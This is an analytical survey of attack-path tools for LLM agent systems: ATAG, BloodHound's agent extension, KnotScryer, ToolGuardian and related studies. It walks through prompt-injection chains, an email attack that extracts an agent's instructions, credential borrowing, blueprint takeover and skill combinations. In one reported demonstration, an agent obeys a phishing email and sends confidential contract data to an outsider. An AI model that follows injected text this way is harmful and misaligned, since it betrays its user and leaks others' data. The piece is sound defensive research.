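ATAG records a missing filter as a fact in its own right. The usual alternative would be a rule with a negative condition, such as "if the agent has no filter". But ordinary logical attack graphs can't trace causes properly through negative conditions, as Wachter notes in *Graph models for Cybersecurity* (2023), although an extension of MulVAL can. The drawback of ATAG's approach is that if nobody notices the missing filter and enters the fact, ATAG treats the agent as protected.

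The weaknesses come from a database that Gandhi and colleagues built because language models had no public catalogue like the one for software vulnerabilities. Each record lists the attack, the exact model version, the kind of tool involved, the severity and, where known, how often the attack succeeded. One record describes an attack that plants a malicious file among the documents a model retrieves. The attack worked 64% of the time on a small version of Llama 3, Meta's open model.

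The database had 44 records for 37 model versions, so most versions had only one recorded weakness. The records came from three papers and from attacks that Gandhi and colleagues carried out. The database's GitHub page, atag2025's *LLM Vulnerability Database Schema*, lists the same three papers and includes an invitation for other researchers to add to the database.

### The trip planner's three steps

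In the attack, a user asks for a five-day cultural trip to Palermo. The attacker adds a sentence to the request telling the planner to prioritise local tips from a particular blog. City selection passes this instruction on, and travel research visits the blog. Hidden text there recommends a bar as one of the best in Palermo, although the coordinates on the page are in the Austrian Alps. Itinerary generation puts the bar in the user's plan.

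ATAG derives this path with three rules:

1. City selection is vulnerable to *prompt injection*. It takes the user's request, it doesn't filter its input, and it runs on GPT-4o-mini, which has a known weakness to malicious links.
2. Travel research is vulnerable to *excessive agency*, meaning here that an attacker can send it to outside sites. City selection is vulnerable to prompt injection and passes its output directly to travel research. Travel research has internet access, and it runs on a model with a known weakness to malicious outside contact.
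3. Itinerary generation is vulnerable to *misinformation*. It produces the final output and gets its material directly from travel research, which is vulnerable to excessive agency. Its model has a known weakness to content that an attacker has prepared.

The derivation uses twelve facts, four at each step, and has no alternative routes, so removing any one fact breaks it. The obvious one to remove is the fact that city selection has no filter. Once someone adds a filter and deletes that fact, the first rule no longer applies. The second rule then lacks one of its conditions, and the third fails in turn.

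Most of the other facts are harder to remove, because travel research needs internet access and the trip planner needs the connections. Adding a filter is the easiest fix, but ATAG overstates its effect. A real filter would stop some malicious requests and let others through, whereas adding one in ATAG removes the whole path from the graph.

The path also disappears if the company switches all three agents to a new model. ATAG looks up weaknesses by model version and finds none for a model with no records, so a company could clear its graph by choosing a model that nobody has tested.

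Ou and colleagues worked around this kind of problem in MulVAL by letting administrators add hypothetical vulnerabilities, to see whether a network would stay secure if someone discovered a new flaw. For 1,000 machines running 20 kinds of program, testing every possible single flaw took 12 seconds, and testing every pair took 273 seconds. An agent tool could similarly enter a hypothetical injection weakness for every model. Untested models would then no longer look safe, though the tool would report more paths, some of them impractical.

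The facts also have to use consistent names. Gandhi and colleagues print the same agent as "travelResearch" in one place and "travelRsrch" in another, and they also spell itinerary generation two ways. Datalog would treat each spelling as a different agent, so the second and third rules would fail. The short forms are probably just meant to fit the page, but a posture tool that collects facts from several products could easily find one agent under two names and miss a path without reporting an error.

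### Scoring a path

ATAG also scores each path so that users can see the riskiest ones first. It starts from the success rates in the database, so an attack that works 60% of the time counts as 0.6. A rule's score is the product of its inputs' scores and a weight for the rule itself, which ATAG reads from a file. The inputs are the weaknesses the rule uses and any earlier goals it depends on. If several rules lead to the same goal, the goal gets the highest of their scores.

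Suppose the three weaknesses in the trip planner have success rates of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, and all the rule weights are 1.

| Goal | Calculation | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| City selection: prompt injection | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| Travel research: excessive agency | 0.60 × 0.5 | 0.30 |
| Itinerary generation: misinformation | 0.30 × 0.4 | 0.12 |

These numbers are invented. Gandhi and colleagues report no path score for either application, and the database has no success rate for one of their attacks on GPT-4o-mini.

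The figure of 0.12 is the attack's chance of success only if the steps are independent, meaning that success at one step doesn't change the chance of success at the next. This is doubtful in the trip planner, because all three agents run on the same model and wording that fools one may well fool the others. If every attempt that worked at the hardest step also worked at the other two, the attack would succeed 40% of the time. Success at one step can also make success at the next less likely, for instance when a message loses the wording it needs on its way through the first agent. The true figure could then be lower than 12%.

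The score also covers only one attempt. An attacker who made ten independent attempts, each with a 12% chance of success, would succeed at least once about 72% of the time. Using only the highest-scoring rule also ignores the attacker's advantage in having more than one route. If a second route to the same goal scored 0.20, ATAG would give the goal 0.20, but an attacker who tried both routes would succeed about 30% of the time if they were independent.

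Another problem appears when paths split and rejoin, as in the second application, an automated email responder. An *orchestrator* agent takes the user's request and delegates the work. A *fetcher* retrieves emails, a *categoriser* sorts them, a *prioritiser* ranks them and a *drafter* writes and sends replies. The attacker first sends an email that threatens the categoriser with termination to make it reveal its instructions, which the drafter then sends to the attacker. In a second email, the attacker asks for recent messages with words like "Confidential" in the subject line, and the drafter replies with their senders, subjects and opening characters.

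ATAG's rule for this data leak has three earlier goals among its conditions: prompt injection in the orchestrator, an email that the categoriser has wrongly sorted, and the leak of instructions. The orchestrator's score therefore enters the final product four times, once directly, once through the wrongly sorted email and twice through the leaked instructions. If that score were 0.5, it would contribute 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.0625. If the attacker had to succeed there only once, it should contribute 0.5, so the repetition alone would make the final score eight times too low.

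The scores are easier to justify as a rough way to compare similar paths than as probabilities. Even then, a path with many rejoining branches will look safer than a simple chain that is equally easy to attack. Gandhi and colleagues also score individual agents, multiplying the success rate of attacks on an agent by its number of connections. This would rank an agent with many connections but nothing valuable above one with few connections that runs the payroll.

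### Known attacks and unknown ones

Gandhi and colleagues conclude that ATAG captured all the weaknesses and attack paths they demonstrated, but they had built the attacks themselves and then written rules to describe them. The case studies show that this kind of graph can represent known attacks on agents, but not whether it can find unknown ones, which is the main reason to search for paths.

ATAG's rules make new discoveries unlikely because each one names a particular attack from the database. For example, ATAG needs one rule for prompt injection through a malicious link and another for prompt injection that tells the model to ignore its context. A third technique added to the database has no effect until someone writes a rule for it. MulVAL's rules are general, so it doesn't need a new one for each technique.

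The rules also follow the layout of the applications closely. Suppose the trip planner had a translation agent between travel research and itinerary generation. The false recommendation could easily survive translation, but ATAG would find no path, because its third rule requires a direct connection between the other two agents. With a more general rule, under which any agent that receives text from a compromised agent may become compromised, ATAG would still find the path, but it would also find many others, some of them false alarms.

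A derivation can also reach the right goal through the wrong steps. In the email responder's graph, the attack starts with prompt injection in the orchestrator, because that agent takes the user's request. In the actual attack, the user's request is harmless and the malicious text arrives in an email that the fetcher retrieves. Filtering the user's request would remove the path from the graph without stopping the email. The trip planner's first rule has a similar gap. It treats any agent that takes a user's request as open to attack, but the scenario includes no explanation of how the attacker gets a sentence into somebody else's request. Stevanovic and Wachter (2026), in *Automating Attack Graph Construction for Agentic Pentesting. Towards Neuro-Symbolic Vulnerability Hunting*, found the same problem with websites. MulVAL reached its goal in all 54 test tasks, but in 24 of them it used none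 of the weaknesses needed to solve the task.

Both applications in the 2025 study ran entirely on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, so the weaknesses may not carry over to current models. The published version, *ATAG* (Gandhi, Tayouri and colleagues, 2026), covers three applications. The 2025 applications had three and five agents, and Gandhi and colleagues leave larger systems to future work. ATAG lists every path separately, so the number of paths could explode, as it did with MulVAL's original path generator.

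ATAG's most serious omission for posture management is permissions. It has a fact for the tools an agent has, but none of its rules for the two applications uses it, and it has no fact for the agent's execution identity. For the online shop's support agent, it could record that the agent reads outside mail and sends replies, but not that the agent queries the order database with its builder's login. ATAG would need new facts for accounts and what they can access, and new rules for what happens when an agent acts for one person with another person's permissions.

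## How can an agent let one person use another's permissions?

An agent that runs on maker credentials uses its builder's permissions, whoever is talking to it. BloodHound Enterprise, a commercial product from the security company SpecterOps, includes the account data that ATAG lacks. It maps the accounts and permissions in a company's systems and searches the map for attack paths. In July 2026 SpecterOps announced an extension, then in preview, that adds agents tied to Entra, Microsoft's service for accounts and logins (Kohler, 2026, *Expanding attack path management to the AI frontier*). Shamir (2026) gives the technical details in *Introducing Attack Path Management for Entra Agents in BloodHound Enterprise*. Kohler and Shamir both work for SpecterOps, so their posts are good evidence of what the extension does but not of how much it helps. Neither gives figures from real companies.

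### An employee, an agent and its maker

In Shamir's main example, an employee with few permissions is allowed to use an agent made in Copilot Studio. The agent uses its maker's credentials, and the maker has access to sensitive resources in Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Suppose the maker is a cloud engineer, the agent answers colleagues' questions about project files, and those files are in a storage account that also holds customers' contracts.

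| Link in the path | Where the setting is | Why somebody allowed it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The employee may invoke the agent | The agent's sharing settings | Everyone has questions about project files |
| The agent acts as the engineer | The connection between the agent's tool and Azure | It worked immediately, and nobody else had to sign in |
| The engineer can read the contracts | Azure's list of roles | The engineer looks after the storage account |

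The employee asks the agent for a contract. The agent calls its storage tool, which logs in to Azure as the engineer. Azure checks whether the engineer is allowed to read the file. The engineer is, so the agent receives the contract and shows it to the employee. This doesn't require a prompt injection, because the agent is supposed to do what its users ask.

Someone reviewing the employee's permissions would find no role on the storage account, and someone reviewing the storage account would find the engineer, who should have access. The permission to use the agent is in a different product and doesn't mention contracts. Even a complete and accurate list of the employee's own permissions would give the wrong answer about what the employee can access, because Azure never checks those permissions.

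A checklist rule would flag this agent for its maker credentials, and path analysis adds what the maker's account can reach. Shamir accepts that a configuration review can show who may invoke the agent, which connection it uses and what the connection's owner may do. The difficulty is joining those facts across Copilot Studio, Power Platform, Entra and Azure. An administrator could do this by hand for one agent. Doing it for hundreds would be a lot of work, and it would have to be repeated, because a path can open when a maker changes jobs and gets new permissions, even if nobody changes the agent.

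The path can also show more access than the employee actually has. In Shamir's description, the graph links the agent to the engineer's account, and that account to everything the engineer can reach. But the agent can do only what its tools allow. If its only tool reads files, the employee can't use it to delete the storage account, even though the engineer could. Shamir describes no step that compares the maker's permissions with the agent's tools, so somebody probably has to make that comparison before treating the whole path as real.

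BeyondTrust's *Inside Copilot Studio* describes maker credentials as a flaw that the security company's researchers keep finding, though it gives no count. Its example is an agent on Slack, a workplace chat service, that answers questions about tickets in the project tracker Jira. If the agent is open to everyone on Slack, guest subcontractors who normally see only a few channels can ask it about tickets.

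### Strangers and editors

Some agents don't require users to log in. If such an agent runs on maker credentials, anyone with the link can act through the maker's account. Shamir calls this an "anonymous-to-authenticated bridge". The company may want public access, for instance to an agent that explains its returns policy. The risk comes from combining public access with a privileged login, and different teams may review the two settings in different administrative screens.

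A checklist rule with two conditions could find every public agent that uses its maker's credentials without a graph, because both settings belong to the same agent and Microsoft's list of misconfigurations has a query for each. The graph again helps by showing what the maker's login can access.

People who can edit an agent have more power than people who can only talk to it. A co-author may be able to change the agent's instructions or tools while it keeps using the maker's login, so that what the co-author has it do is attributed to the maker's account. Suppose the engineer had limited the storage tool to reading the project folder. An ordinary user couldn't change that limit, but a co-author could remove it and then ask for the contracts. Microsoft lists maker credentials as a way around separation of duties, the practice of dividing a sensitive job so that no one person can do all of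 it.

### Flows that call other flows

Power Automate is Microsoft's product for automating office work. A *flow* is a series of actions, such as saving an attachment and then notifying a manager. An agent can use a flow as a tool, and that flow can start a child flow, which may run on its own connections.

Say an employee asks an agent about a late expense claim. The agent calls a flow that the finance team built to look up claims. That flow calls a child flow from the payroll team to find out where the money went, and the child flow logs in to the payroll system as the payroll manager. The payroll system returns the bank details after checking only the payroll manager's permissions, not those of the employee or the agent's maker.

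The agent's settings show only a call to the finance team's flow. The finance team may not know whose login the child flow uses, and the payroll team may not know that an agent can trigger that flow. This example shows the need for a graph better than the public agent does, because no rule about a single agent's settings would find the payroll manager's login.

### One blueprint, many agents

Entra Agent ID, a newer part of Entra, gives agents their own accounts. That should reduce the need for borrowed logins, but it creates a different route from one identity to another. Each agent identity belongs to a *blueprint*, a template that also holds the credentials for every identity made from it. Datadog's three-part series *Entra Agent ID* (2026) explains that an ordinary application gets one account in each *tenant* (one organisation's separate copy of Entra), while a blueprint can have up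 to 250 agent identities per tenant, each with its own permissions.

Nobody can add a credential directly to an agent identity, so an attacker can't add a password to a single agent. Software that needs to act as an agent first uses the blueprint's credential to get a token for that agent, then exchanges that token for a second one that lets it act as the agent. Anyone who can add a credential to the blueprint can therefore log in as any of its agents.

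Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) demonstrates this in a test tenant. The tester started with a compromised account that owned a blueprint, added a credential, and logged in as one of the blueprint's agents. The agent had permission to assign roles, so the tester used it to give the original account the Global Administrator role, the most powerful in Entra. Microsoft doesn't let agents hold that role, but this agent could still assign it to another account.

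Compass Security also ran roughly 460 tests of who could change these objects, and only 60 succeeded. A blueprint's owners, Agent ID Administrators and AI Administrators were among those who could do everything the tests tried on it. Application Administrators, who can take over ordinary applications by adding credentials, had no control over blueprints. A company that reviews only its older administrator roles would therefore miss some of the people who control blueprints.

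An agent can also inherit permissions from its blueprint that don't appear on the agent's own record, so a review of the agent alone could miss worrying ones. To find inherited permissions, Compass Security had to check what the blueprint allows its agents to inherit and what the tenant has granted to the blueprint's local account.

The blueprint may also belong to another company. If a supplier publishes a blueprint and its customers create agents from it, one credential stolen from the supplier works in every customer's tenant. In November 2026, TechRadar's *New 'BluePhishing' scam sees criminals spoof AI agents* covered research by the security company Proofpoint in which the attacker acts as the supplier, making a blueprint and sending someone at the target company a link to approve it. The approval page is Microsoft's own, so there is no fake website to notice. A graph of the target's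 settings can't contain this path until someone approves the blueprint, because the target has no connection to it before then.

### Which links the extension draws

The extension adds a link only when it can confirm the relationship. For maker credentials, BloodHound creates a link called "AZAgent_ActsAs" only after confirming that the agent uses a login other than its user's. Shamir lists what else the extension did and didn't cover in July 2026.

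| Area | Links it draws | Links it omits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entra Agent ID | From a blueprint to its agents, from owners and administrators to what they control, and from agents to their existing Entra accounts | None listed |
| Copilot Studio | From people to agents they own or may invoke, and from agents to their flows, connections and confirmed makers | Any change of login it can't confirm |
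| Power Automate | From flows to child flows and to the connections they use | Who may run a flow without editing it, who shares a connection, and which identity a connection leads to |
| Foundry | Projects, and roles that cover a whole Foundry account | Agents and their identities, links between agents, connections inside projects, and roles that cover a single project |

Shamir argues that an attack graph is useful only if each link stands for something an attacker could do. That's reasonable, since one wrong link can produce false paths for everyone upstream of it. But if the graph leaves out a real link, a company could wrongly conclude that there is no attack path.

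This limitation affects the payroll example most. BloodHound can show that the agent calls the finance team's flow, which calls a child flow that uses a connection to the payroll system. If I read the list of omissions correctly, it can't yet show that the connection logs in as the payroll manager.

The path would then stop one step before the part that matters. An employee allowed to run the finance team's flow without going through the agent wouldn't appear either.

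The extension may also miss co-authors. Shamir says permission to edit an agent can be more powerful than permission to invoke it, but the list of what the extension models for Copilot Studio includes owners and doesn't mention co-authors. For a supplier's blueprint, the graph can include the local account and the agents created from it, but the people who control the credentials are in the supplier's tenant, which the customer can't inspect.

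### Defender's attack paths

Defender also searches for attack paths, but the two examples Microsoft published in January 2026 show how an attacker could reach an agent, and neither involves a change of login. Both start at an API exposed to the internet. One leads to an agent that draws on sensitive data. For that path, Defender identifies the data's source, such as a storage container, and gives steps to fix the problem.

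The other path leads to a *coordinator agent* on Foundry, which directs other agents. Suppose a coordinator takes requests from customers and passes them to a billing agent. The billing agent could look well protected because it accepts no messages from outside, but it follows the coordinator's instructions. An attacker who controls the coordinator can misuse every agent under it, and a coordinator that deals with customers is also easier to reach. In Microsoft's example the path ends at the coordinator, so the security team has to work out what the agents below it can do.

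For a while, BloodHound's extension and Microsoft Defender had nearly opposite gaps. The extension didn't yet show Foundry agents. As of April 2026, Defender's inventory offered posture recommendations for Foundry agents but only discovery for Copilot Studio agents, whose settings administrators had to check by running queries.

Defender's coverage has kept changing. When agent features moved to the Agent 365 licence in July, Foundry agents disappeared from Cloud Security Explorer, a tool for searching Defender's map of a company's cloud. Microsoft said licensed customers would keep the inventory and the Foundry recommendations, among other features, but didn't say whether they would keep attack paths. Microsoft's *Ignite 2026* (2026) then announced a preview of risk assessments and recommendations for agents built on Amazon Bedrock, Google's Gemini and Vertex AI, and Anthropic's Claude.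 These help a company compare agents across platforms, but assessing an agent's risk is different from finding attack paths through it.

### Using the invoking user's login

The most direct fix is to make the agent use the login of whoever invokes it. Azure would then check the employee's permissions and deny access to the contract. Microsoft lets administrators require this for an *environment* (a workspace that holds a set of agents and flows) or for a group of environments. The control was due for general release on 25 August 2026, according to a Microsoft notice that itelio reposted. The control is off by default, so makers can keep using their own credentials until an administrator turns it on.

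Turning on this control affects every agent in the environment at once, including those already in use. In their next conversation, users have to sign in to each service the agent needs. If the agent uses a flow as a tool, they also have to sign in for that flow's connections. Microsoft's documentation doesn't mention child flows. The control also blocks stored API keys, which will break some agents that never used anyone's personal login.

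With this correction, agents that run on a schedule or start by themselves fail, because nobody is there to sign in. The online shop therefore can't use it, since its agent starts when an email arrives from a customer who has no account. Even when a user is present, Microsoft supports user logins for tools in Teams, SharePoint and custom websites, but not in mobile apps or on the demonstration website that comes with Copilot Studio.

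A less obvious drawback of using each employee's own login is that it can break agents designed to show people a small part of data they can't see in full. An agent that tells employees how much leave they have left might read a personnel table that no ordinary employee can open. If it used the employee's login, it would stop working unless the personnel department gave everyone access to the table, which would be worse than the original problem. Microsoft's guidance accepts the maker's login for low-risk tasks, such as finding the support team's phone number for a postcode.

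A dedicated account with narrow permissions suits the leave agent better. The account still has to read everyone's leave balance, so the tool must return only the balance of the person asking. It doesn't need access to salaries or anything else the maker can see. Each employee would still have a path to the account, though that path would expose much less data. However, someone has to create the account, decide what it needs and maintain it, which is the work the shop's builder avoided by using a personal login.

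Running an agent under the user's own login doesn't stop prompt injection either. If the cloud engineer asks the agent to summarise a hostile document and it follows instructions in the document, it acts with the engineer's permissions. Using each user's own login closes the employee's route to the contracts, but an outsider who can get a document in front of the engineer still has a route.

Companies can also leave the agent's login unchanged and reduce the number of people who can invoke or edit the agent. Microsoft recommends limiting both sharing and credentials. Limiting sharing is easy when five people use an agent, but it defeats the purpose of an agent meant for the whole company.

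### Protecting blueprints

None of this helps with blueprints, because the attacker logs in as the agent without having to invoke it. Datadog advises companies to restrict the roles and permissions that let someone add a blueprint credential, and to remove permissions that agents don't need. It also recommends replacing secrets (password-like strings that people often leave in code) with certificates or with federated credentials, which rely on a login from another trusted system. This makes an existing credential harder to steal, but it doesn't stop a compromised owner from adding a new one.

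A customer using a supplier's blueprint can't see, restrict or replace its credentials. The customer's sign-in logs show when the blueprint logs in with a secret, so the customer can ask the supplier to use something safer, but the logs don't show a secret that an attacker has added and not yet used. Datadog suggests recreating the blueprint in the customer's own tenant where possible, though the customer then has to protect the credentials. Otherwise the customer can only limit what the supplier's agents may do, and any permission the agents get is in effect a permission for the supplier.

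## Can components that pass every check still form an attack path?

BloodHound follows logins and permissions, but an attack path can also run through the agent itself, when the agent passes one skill's output to another. Suppose an agent has one skill for reading email and another for sending it. Each does what its description says, so both can pass a scanner that inspects skills one at a time. Together they let a stranger send a message to the inbox and get other people's messages back. The online shop's agent had the same weakness, but one person had chosen both its mailbox and its email tool. People install skills from different developers at different times, so possibly nobody considers what the skills can do together.

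In *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2026) present KnotScryer, a program that searches for such combinations. They ran it on skills from ClawHub, a public marketplace that scans each submitted skill's scripts and declared permissions and labels the skill "clean" if it passes every check. They assume an attacker who can only write something that a skill will fetch, such as a web page, a comment on social media or a bug report on a public coding site. The attacker can't publish a skill, change the user's request or alter the agent's software.

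### When one skill can feed another

KnotScryer starts by summarising each skill from its instructions, declarations and scripts. The summary lists the skill's inputs and outputs, who can see the outputs, and any effects that matter for security, such as sending data over the network. It then links an output of one skill to an input of another if four conditions all hold:

- The types are compatible, so the receiving skill can use the kind of data that the other produces. A web address, for instance, can serve as text.
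- The agent can see the output, because the skill returns it to the agent or leaves it in the agent's workspace.
- The agent can supply the input, for example as task text, an argument to a command or the body of a web request.
- The files of both skills contain evidence for this. A guess from a vague description isn't enough.

Matching skills by data type alone would link a huge number of them, because so many produce and accept text. The agent carries the data from one skill to the other, so it must be able to read the first skill's output and supply the second's input. One ClawHub skill writes security scan results to a local log that the agent never sees, so KnotScryer draws no link from that log. Another needs a login token that the agent can't provide, so KnotScryer draws no link to it.

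A link isn't a fault. An agent that passes a document from a reading skill to a summarising skill is doing its job.

### Following data to a forbidden action

KnotScryer looks for faults by tracking certain data along the links. It has four policies, each with its own starting points and forbidden destinations.

| Policy | What the search tracks | Forbidden destination | What makes a route safe |
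| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data exfiltration | Private or secret data, and anything derived from it | An unauthorised transfer to the outside | Removing the sensitive parts, declassifying the data, or explicit authorisation |
| Indirect prompt injection | Untrusted content from the internet or a third party | The agent's context or a task it carries out | Cleaning or isolating the content |
| Code execution | Code or commands | A command line or a task the agent carries out | Explicit authorisation |
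| Fact poisoning | Manipulative content | Memory, configuration or other lasting records | Cleaning the content, or authorisation to write |

For the two email skills, the search starts at the output of the reading skill, which the summary marks as private. It follows a link from there to the text input of the sending skill. That skill sends its input to an outside address without requiring authorisation, so KnotScryer reports a chain. If the skill had required explicit authorisation, the search would have marked the route as safe and stopped following it.

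These policies are general, much like MulVAL's rules, so a new skill needs only a summary. The search also records where the data came from, since two chains that end at the same skill may need different fixes. To keep the search manageable, KnotScryer limits the length of a chain, the number of results for each policy and the number of links from each output, so it can miss chains that fall outside these limits.

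Each candidate then goes through two tests. In the first, KnotScryer places a marker on the data at the start of the chain and replays its movement through the graph to check that nothing stops it before the forbidden action. No skill runs during this test, so it can't catch a mistake in the summaries. In the second, a language model judges whether one plausible task would use the skills in that order. The model can confirm or downgrade a chain but can't add one.

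### The 612 chains

KnotScryer reported 612 chains among 13,598 clean skills on ClawHub in May 2026. Li and colleagues then attacked all 612 on an isolated network, using three open-source agent frameworks (the software that runs the model and loads its skills) with three models each. For each chain, they planted text in the content that the first skill fetches. They then gave the agent a general task that called only for that skill, and checked whether it went on to use the last skill in the chain. They made at most two attempts per chain with each pairing of framework and model, and needed only one to succeed.

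| Share of chains exploited | GLM-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hermes | 92.2% | 65.0% | 82.8% |
| OpenClaw | 71.7% | 92.3% | 51.1% |
| OpenCode | 93.0% | 68.0% | 96.9% |

The attack chains succeeded 79.2% of the time on average across the nine combinations of model and framework. With each model, nearly all the chains worked on at least one framework. The share that failed on all three was highest with GPT-5.5, at 2.8%.

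OpenClaw had the lowest average of the three frameworks. Li and colleagues attribute this to its protection against certain network requests and a gateway that controls some calls to skills. That can't be the whole explanation, because OpenClaw was easily the most vulnerable of the three with Claude Sonnet 4.6. A company that tests a chain on one framework and model therefore learns rather little about another combination.

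Li and colleagues demonstrated the email chain more fully on Hermes with GLM-5.1. The inbox held a phishing email from the attacker and a finance chief's message with confidential contract amounts. The user asked the agent to check the email and deal with whatever needed doing. The agent read both messages, followed the attacker's instructions and used the sending skill to pass on the amounts and the vendors' names. When they removed the sending skill and tried again, the agent refused to send the data.

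That control confirms that the attack needed a way to send email, but a checklist rule with two conditions would flag an agent that reads strangers' messages and can write to anyone, without needing a graph. KnotScryer is more useful for less obvious pairs. In another example, one skill inspects projects on GitLab, a site for sharing code, and another installs and runs software projects. Text in a public GitLab issue could get the agent to install and run a project of the attacker's choice. To find this pair, a tool has to infer that inspecting a project includes reading what strangers have written about it, and that deploying a project means running its code.

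The phishing email in the demonstration named the sending skill, which gave the attacker an advantage, since a real outsider would usually have to guess which skills were installed. That advantage may be smaller than it seems. *CompoSkill* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that an attacker who knew only the user's job got agents to form a risky chain in up to 80.6% of cases, compared with 83.3% for one who knew the installed skills. However, forming a chain is easier than completing the attack.

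The 612 chains were also found among skills in a marketplace, not among skills installed on one computer. The 13,598 skills form about 92 million possible pairs, so even if every chain had only two skills, somebody who installed 20 skills at random would have roughly a one in 800 chance of getting a complete chain. The true figure is probably higher because people don't choose skills at random. Somebody who wants an agent to read email, for example, may well want it to send email too. The study has no data on which skills people install together.

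### What the link conditions remove

Li and colleagues tested the conditions on what the agent can see and supply by removing each in turn and running KnotScryer on 1,062 popular skills. They then attacked the resulting chains with GLM-5.1 on all three frameworks.

| Version of KnotScryer | Change in links | Candidate chains | Average share exploited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All four conditions | None | 13 | Not reported for these 13 |
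| Without "the agent can see the output" | +438% | 126 | 40.0% |
| Without "the agent can supply the input" | +84% | 103 | 33.2% |

The comparison figure is the 85.6% average for GLM-5.1 on the 612 chains from the full marketplace. The conditions clearly remove many false alarms, but they seem to remove real chains too. An average of 40% of the 126 chains is about 50 working chains, yet the full version reported only 13 chains. One possible reason is that an agent with file system access can open files that no skill has exposed to it.

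Li and colleagues also compared KnotScryer with two simpler methods on the popular skills. One gives each skill coarse risk tags and connects any source of risky data with any skill that could misuse it. The other connects all compatible types and follows the links. The tag-based method produced 829,462 connections and the type-based method produced 1,047,207, so the researchers attacked a random sample of 500 from each. With GLM-5.1, the agents exploited 16.5% of the tag-based sample and 18.2% of the type-based one.

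These figures aren't directly comparable with KnotScryer's 85.6%, which comes from the full marketplace after a language model had reviewed the chains. The simpler methods' candidates came from popular skills and had no such review, so the review or the choice of skills could explain some of the gap. A closer comparison uses only popular skills and counts a chain if it worked on at least one framework. All 13 of KnotScryer's chains did, compared with at least 41% of the tag-based sample and at least 44% of the type-based sample. Those two percentages are minimums because they count only results on Hermes. KnotScryer still does much better, though 13 chains is a small sample.

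Li and colleagues couldn't measure how many working chains KnotScryer missed, because nobody has a complete list of those on ClawHub. Their test of the tag-based method suggests that KnotScryer missed many. Even on OpenCode, the framework that resisted this method best, 8 of the 500 candidates (1.6%) worked. At that rate, about 13,000 of the 829,462 connections would work. This estimate is rough, because it rests on eight successes and many of the connections may be near-duplicates, but it is far higher than the 13 chains KnotScryer found.

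A security team can review 13 chains and can't review 829,462 connections, so the trade may well be worthwhile.

KnotScryer also omits data that moves between skills without passing through the agent, for example in a shared file. *Scan Before You Install* (Gandhi, Aviv and colleagues, 2026) describes a backup skill that copies login keys into a shared folder and a debugging skill that uploads recent files from that folder. An attacker who can get the agent to use the skills in that order obtains the keys, even if the agent never reads the keys itself. The researchers' scanner links skills through shared files, environment variables (settings that programs on a computer can read) and calls from one skill to another. It found two dangerous combinations in 1,587 skills from popular GitHub repositories, and the researchers built a working attack for each. One combination connected a skill that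 retrieves past conversations with one that posts to Slack.

### Would separate checks have been enough?

Every skill in the 612 chains had passed ClawHub's checks. Li and colleagues also looked up the verdicts of a Cisco scanner that examines one skill at a time. The scanner had labelled every skill safe in 84 chains (13.7%) and had flagged at least one skill in each of 522 others. The remaining 6 chains had missing or incomplete labels.

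Components that passed every check still formed at least 84 attack chains, but a second scanner would have given some warning about most of the other chains. Li and colleagues object that such a warning concerns one suspicious skill and doesn't describe the route from the source to the forbidden action. That's true, and the description would help somebody who wants to keep both skills and block the connection between them. A company that refused to install any flagged skill would avoid all 522 chains without knowing they existed. That policy would be useless if the scanner flagged most of the 13,598 skills, and the study doesn't report how many it flagged.

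Cisco's scanner has an option to compare skills, but according to Gandhi, Aviv and colleagues it only checks whether their descriptions overlap. The two email skills would be just as dangerous together even if their descriptions were entirely different.

A cruder way to check combinations is to add up what the skills can do. In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) took 651 ClawHub skills that each passed their safety rules and applied the same rules to every pair. One rule forbids reading files together with sending data over the network, so a pair fails if one skill reads files and the other sends data. This flagged 47,075 of 211,575 pairs, or 22.25%. A person then reviewed 200 of the matches with help from two language models, and the results imply that only about 18.2% of all matches were real risks. The reviewer could see the models' answers before deciding, which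 may have influenced the figure. Even so, a user warned about more than a fifth of all pairs would soon stop reading the warnings if most were false.

Two experiments tested whether combining skills changes what an agent does. In one, reported in *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, Xie, Du and colleagues (2026) built 150 cases in which one skill finds a target, such as a device, and another can change it. The agents never caused harm with only the finding skill. They did so in 1.4% of trials on average with only the acting skill, and in 33.6% with both. The experiment's design guarantees part of this difference, because a trial counted as harmful only if the agent acted on the target that the finding skill had discovered. The differences between models are more informative. With both skills available, DeepSeek-V4 caused harm in 91.5% of trials and Claude Opus 4.5 in none, although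 a graph of the skills would show the same path for both models.

Wang and colleagues asked six models to download a program and run it, varying only the skills listed in the prompt. The models complied in 17 of 18 trials with no skills, 12 of 18 with an unrelated pair of skills, and 11 of 18 with the pair that the researchers' rules had flagged for this attack. So the flagged pair didn't make the models more likely to comply.

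This is compatible with the result from Xie and colleagues. In the download test, the models received the harmful request directly and only had to answer it, not run anything. That test measured whether a model complies with a request, which a skill is unlikely to change. In the other experiment, the agents needed both skills to find the target and act on it. An attack requires both a model that complies and skills that make the action possible.

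### Blocking a combination while the agent works

A company may need two tools that are dangerous together. It can let the agent keep both and block harmful combinations of calls as the agent runs. This is runtime protection, not posture management, although the rules look similar. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) uses a logic language whose rules resemble the Datalog rules in attack graphs. It collects facts about each tool from its description, its behaviour in tests and, where available, its code. It checks each tool before admitting it, then checks each call against what the current task permits.

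In the main ToolGuardian example, one tool reads a database and another updates projects on GitHub. Each passes the admission check because neither one both reads sensitive data and sends it out. The task also permits the two actions. ToolGuardian still blocks the workflow because a rule forbids an external update after a sensitive read unless someone has written an exception.

ToolGuardian made the right decision in all 20 test scenarios, 8 of which involved several steps. Ravindran and Deochake designed the scenarios and the rules together, so this mainly shows that the rules work as intended. A more useful test used a second version, written in ordinary Python, with the rules about combinations removed. This version checked each call separately and handled every single-step scenario correctly, but only four of the eight multi-step ones.

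The printed version of the rule checks only the order of events, not whether the update contains anything from the database. The online shop's agent reads the order database and then emails someone outside the company every time it answers a customer, so the rule would block every normal reply. An exception for that workflow would also let the attack through. The shop needs a rule that compares whose orders the agent has read with who will receive the email.

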